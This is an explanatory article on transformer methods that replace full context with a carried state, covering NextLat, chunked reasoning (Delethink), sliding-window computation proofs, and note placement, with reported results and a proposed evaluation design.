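All four models scored 100% on next-turn legality. NextLat did better than ordinary training on every other measure, but a model trained to predict several future tokens separately matched its score with detours and had almost the same rank. NextLat stands out only on the equal-state test, where it scored six points higher than ordinary training, and there is no figure for variation between training runs to compare that lead with. A low rank is also weak evidence by itself, because vectors that stored almost no information would also have a low rank.

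Ordinary training did much better here than in the original study, where the random-walk model passed only 50% of equal-state pairs. Teoh and colleagues used a much smaller network with the same number of layers, but trained it for six passes through the data instead of one. They also tested it on shorter trips, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, training for longer may matter as much as changing the loss.

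The benefits for ordinary language are smaller. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat slightly worsened perplexity, from 10.52 to 10.88, but raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) applied the method to small models trained on 10 million words, where it improved five of seven fine-tuned language-understanding scores and the fit to human reading data, though changing the attention mechanism mattered more for grammar.

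### Running on the state alone

NextLat doesn't change how the transformer runs. Developers can discard the dynamics model after training, and the transformer still attends to its whole history. Teoh and colleagues' main experiments don't restrict the trained transformer's attention, so they don't show whether it would still perform well if it couldn't attend to early tokens.

One reason to expect trouble is that the theorem concerns the final layer's vector, which is too high in the stack for any layer to use when processing the next token. The theorem doesn't require the lower layers to store useful summaries, though they might have learned to.

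The dynamics model takes the transformer's final vector as input, and in one experiment Teoh and colleagues ran it without the transformer after the first token. The task was to track even rearrangements of five objects, which is in the same hard class as tracking five cups. They trained a two-layer transformer with NextLat on sequences of 12 rearrangements, and the transformer failed on longer sequences. The dynamics model started from the transformer's vector for the first token, updated it alone for the rest of the sequence, and was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36. So on this task a carried vector could replace the history. But there are only 60 possible arrangements, which take less than six bits to store, so the result is little evidence that a carried vector could replace the text of a novel.

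The dynamics model can also draft ordinary text for the transformer to check. On Wikipedia, the transformer accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens at a time, although training covered only two steps ahead. Each draft starts from a vector that the transformer computed with full attention, so the result shows only that this vector helps predict the next several tokens, not pages of text.

Another solution is to feed a vector back in at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can use it. Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, using a task with a known state. In each round, several experts make yes-or-no predictions, the model makes its own, and then it receives the right answer. A classic algorithm keeps one weight per expert and raises it whenever that expert is right, so the weights can replace the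 record of all earlier rounds. At the end of each round, their transformer adds its output to a special input token for the next round. They prove that such a token can hold the logarithms of all the weights.

The small trained model, which carried a vector between rounds, made better predictions than an identical model that could carry only one vocabulary token. This comparison favours the vector, which can hold far more information than a token. The small model also made better predictions than Qwen-3-14B and DeepSeek-V3, which kept notes in plain English, but it had trained on this task and they had only received instructions.

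### Reasoning in chunks

Text can also carry a state back to the bottom of the stack, and it works with existing models. In Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, a reasoning model works on a problem in chunks and loses most of its earlier reasoning at the end of each one. Their method, Delethink, has these steps:

1. The model receives the question and writes up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. If it reaches an answer, it stops.
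2. Otherwise, the software clears the key-value cache. It builds a new prompt from the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,096 tokens.
3. The model continues for up to 4,096 more tokens.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model answers or has used five chunks, which allow 24,576 tokens of reasoning in total.

This is truncation in the strict sense, so only the text carries over, and the model doesn't write a separate summary. Each new chunk adds 4,096 tokens, and exactly those tokens carry over at the next boundary. A result that the model writes once is therefore available for one more chunk and then lost unless the model repeats it.

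Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters this way, using reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The model earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and training reinforces the reasoning in every chunk of a successful attempt. The training does not specify what the model should carry over. A comparison model was trained with the same settings but kept up to 24,576 tokens of reasoning in view.

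The chunked model scored somewhat higher than the comparison model on three sets of competition problems, and about the same or slightly higher on science questions and programming. Another comparison model, which could write only 8,192 tokens, scored 5.5% lower than the chunked one, so the later chunks were useful. The chunked model also kept improving when it could write up to 128,000 tokens at test time, while the others stopped improving near their training length.

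#### What it costs

Each chunk has a fixed maximum length, so total computation grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. But the model processes most tokens twice, once when writing them and again after the next reset. For 24,576 tokens of reasoning, it processes 40,960 tokens, 67% more than in a single pass. It makes 44% fewer query-key comparisons, but attention is a small part of the computation at this length. Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that the method saves arithmetic only beyond about 30,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it needs one-seventeenth as much arithmetic.

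Training with chunks was slightly faster even at 24,576 tokens (215 seconds per step against 249), because small caches let each accelerator work on more problems at once. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, training on one H100 accelerator would take an estimated 7 months with chunks and 27 months without.

#### Results without training

Models never trained with resets could already work this way. The table compares their scores, in percent, when reasoning in one pass of up to 32,000 tokens and when reasoning in chunks. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

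| Model | AIME 2024, one pass | AIME 2024, chunks | AIME 2025, one pass | AIME 2025, chunks | GPQA, one pass | GPQA, chunks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 29.3 | 37.2 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 54.4 | 64.1 | 40.5 | 47.1 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 68.9 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

In one pass, the smallest model stops improving at about 32,000 tokens, but in chunks it goes on for longer and solves more problems. This does not show that forgetting improves reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that short prompts make a model behave as though it still had plenty of room. They found a similar gain of almost four points when they ran the ordinary 24,576-token model in chunks of 8,192 tokens, but no such effect with chunks of 16,384.

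The carry-over is also large. Each reset preserves about ten textbook pages, based on the paper's estimate that 8,000 tokens fill almost 20. In a separate experiment with chunks of 8,000 tokens, reducing the carry-over from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 hardly changed the accuracy of the R1-Distill models. The state they need to carry may be small, or they may solve much of the problem again from the question. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrote longer chains of reasoning, did better with a larger carry-over on mathematics and programming. With chunks of only 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models almost never finished.

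### A window used as a queue

In principle, a transformer with a sliding window can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, by restating its working before that working leaves the window. Li, Mao and Teng (2026) prove this in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, and their transformer doesn't need the position information that models normally receive with each token.

The proof treats the window as a queue. A Post machine, a model of computation as powerful as a Turing machine, has a small internal state and a queue of symbols. At each step, it removes the symbol at the front, and that symbol and the state determine what it adds at the back. A sliding window behaves similarly, since each new token enters at one end and the oldest leaves at the other.

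Without position information, the transformer can identify which token has just left the window, though not which remaining token is oldest. Suppose the window contains A, B and B, and the transformer writes C. If the number of As changes from odd to even while the number of Bs stays even, the token that left was an A. The transformer needs only these odd-or-even counts and a small state that it includes in the tokens it writes.

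A model that writes out its whole memory at each step has to copy 999 unchanged symbols to change one symbol in a memory of 1,000. A computation that takes a Turing machine $t$ steps and $s$ cells of memory can therefore take the model on the order of $t\times s$ steps.

The window in this proof starts at the length of the input and grows as the computation needs more memory, because the model can keep an old token when it adds a new one. A window with a fixed limit has a finite number of possible contents, so it can't serve as unlimited memory. The construction also needs numerical precision that increases slowly with the window's length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

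### Notes for a second reading

A model that writes notes while reading may have to choose what to record before it reaches the information that determines what matters. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) calculates how much memory this can require. Suppose a task has $2^b$ possible states, and each item in a long text changes the state. If the initial state is given first, the model can update it item by item and needs only $b$ bits of memory. If the initial state is given last, the model has to store the final state for every possible initial state, which takes $b\cdot2^b$ bits in the worst case. For 256 states, that is 2,048 bits instead of 8.

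Many tasks are much easier than the worst case. For example, any sequence of swaps of five cups produces one of 120 rearrangements, so seven bits are enough to store the result, whether or not the model knows the starting order.

Zou and Tang used this idea to improve a second reading. They ran each model five times on a long-context problem, saved its reasoning and then gave it the same problem with that reasoning included. In one version the reasoning came before the long text, and in the other it came after. These are the results on a task that requires finding a node's parents in a long list of graph connections:

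| Model | First reading | Reasoning placed after the text | Reasoning placed before the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 29.2% | 43.0% | 81.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.4% | 83.2% | 100.0% |

Placing the reasoning first scored higher in 26 of 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Both versions contain the same words, so the advantage comes from having the reasoning available while the model reads. Comparing either version with the first reading is less fair, because the second reading draws on five earlier attempts.

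In this method the model receives the whole text again, so the notes guide its use of the history but don't replace it. The results therefore don't show that the reasoning alone would be enough.

### How a written state fails

Once the history is gone, the model can't use its notes to recover a fact it left out of them. For example, a list of where the chess pieces stand doesn't show whether a player may still castle. Aghajohari and colleagues looked for such failures with crosswords, where a solver has to remember every word already found. Without extra training, chunked reasoning did about as well as ordinary reasoning on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 grids.

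The risk of losing information grows with each reset. A later version of Delethink allows 96,000 tokens, with at most 22 resets. If a model has a 99% chance of preserving a particular fact at each reset, independently of the others, the fact survives all 22 about 80% of the time. Over a million tokens, there would be 254 resets, and the fact would survive about 8% of the time.

Mistakes can persist as well. If the notes contain a wrong result, such as "x = 14", without its derivation, the model can't find the mistake by rereading and has to derive x again from the question. Each rewrite can also introduce new mistakes. A model that miscopies one token in 100,000 makes, on average, one error per 100 rewrites of a 1,000-token memory.

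Chunked reasoning suits mathematics because the question is short and stays in every prompt, so the model can select which intermediate results to keep by whether they help answer it. A model that condenses a 300-page contract before anyone has asked about it has no question to guide that selection. Aghajohari and colleagues say their method could never work for tasks like long-context retrieval, where the answer may depend on any part of the text.

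### A test that discards the history

Testing a written state involves running the model up to a boundary, having it write its notes, and comparing several ways of continuing. The example scores are invented.

| What the model receives after the boundary | Example score |
| --- | --- |
| Question, whole history and notes | 90% |
| Question and notes only | 78% |
| Question and a correct state written by a program | 88% |
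| Question and the most recent text, at the same length as the notes | 65% |
| Question only | 40% |

Discarding the history lowers the score by 12 points here. Giving the model a correct state recovers ten of them, so most of the loss comes from what the model wrote in its notes and little from how it used them. The last row shows how well the model does without any record of its progress. If that score were 75%, the notes would be adding only three points, and a small drop after discarding the history would not be evidence that the notes were good. This control would also show whether the R1-Distill models used what they carried over or mostly started again.

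Chess is a convenient task for this because a program can write the correct state from the list of moves. The model reads 60 moves and writes down the position. The tester then deletes the moves and asks where a particular piece can go. Ordinary documents have no correct state to supply, but the other four conditions can still be used.

The software must clear the cache at the boundary and recompute the notes' keys and values from their text, because the old ones may contain information from the history that the words don't. Running the test once with the old keys and values and once with the new ones measures how much. Each version should also have the same number of tokens left for its answer, since a model that reasons for longer after a reset may score higher just because of the extra reasoning.

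The tester should repeat the test with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more boundaries, because a loss too small to detect after one can become large after twenty. Some of the questions should be ones the model could not have anticipated when it wrote its notes. A model that has never had its history deleted may write poor notes only because its training never required good ones. Testing it again after training with resets helps show whether that was the cause or whether the model has a lasting inability to compress the task.
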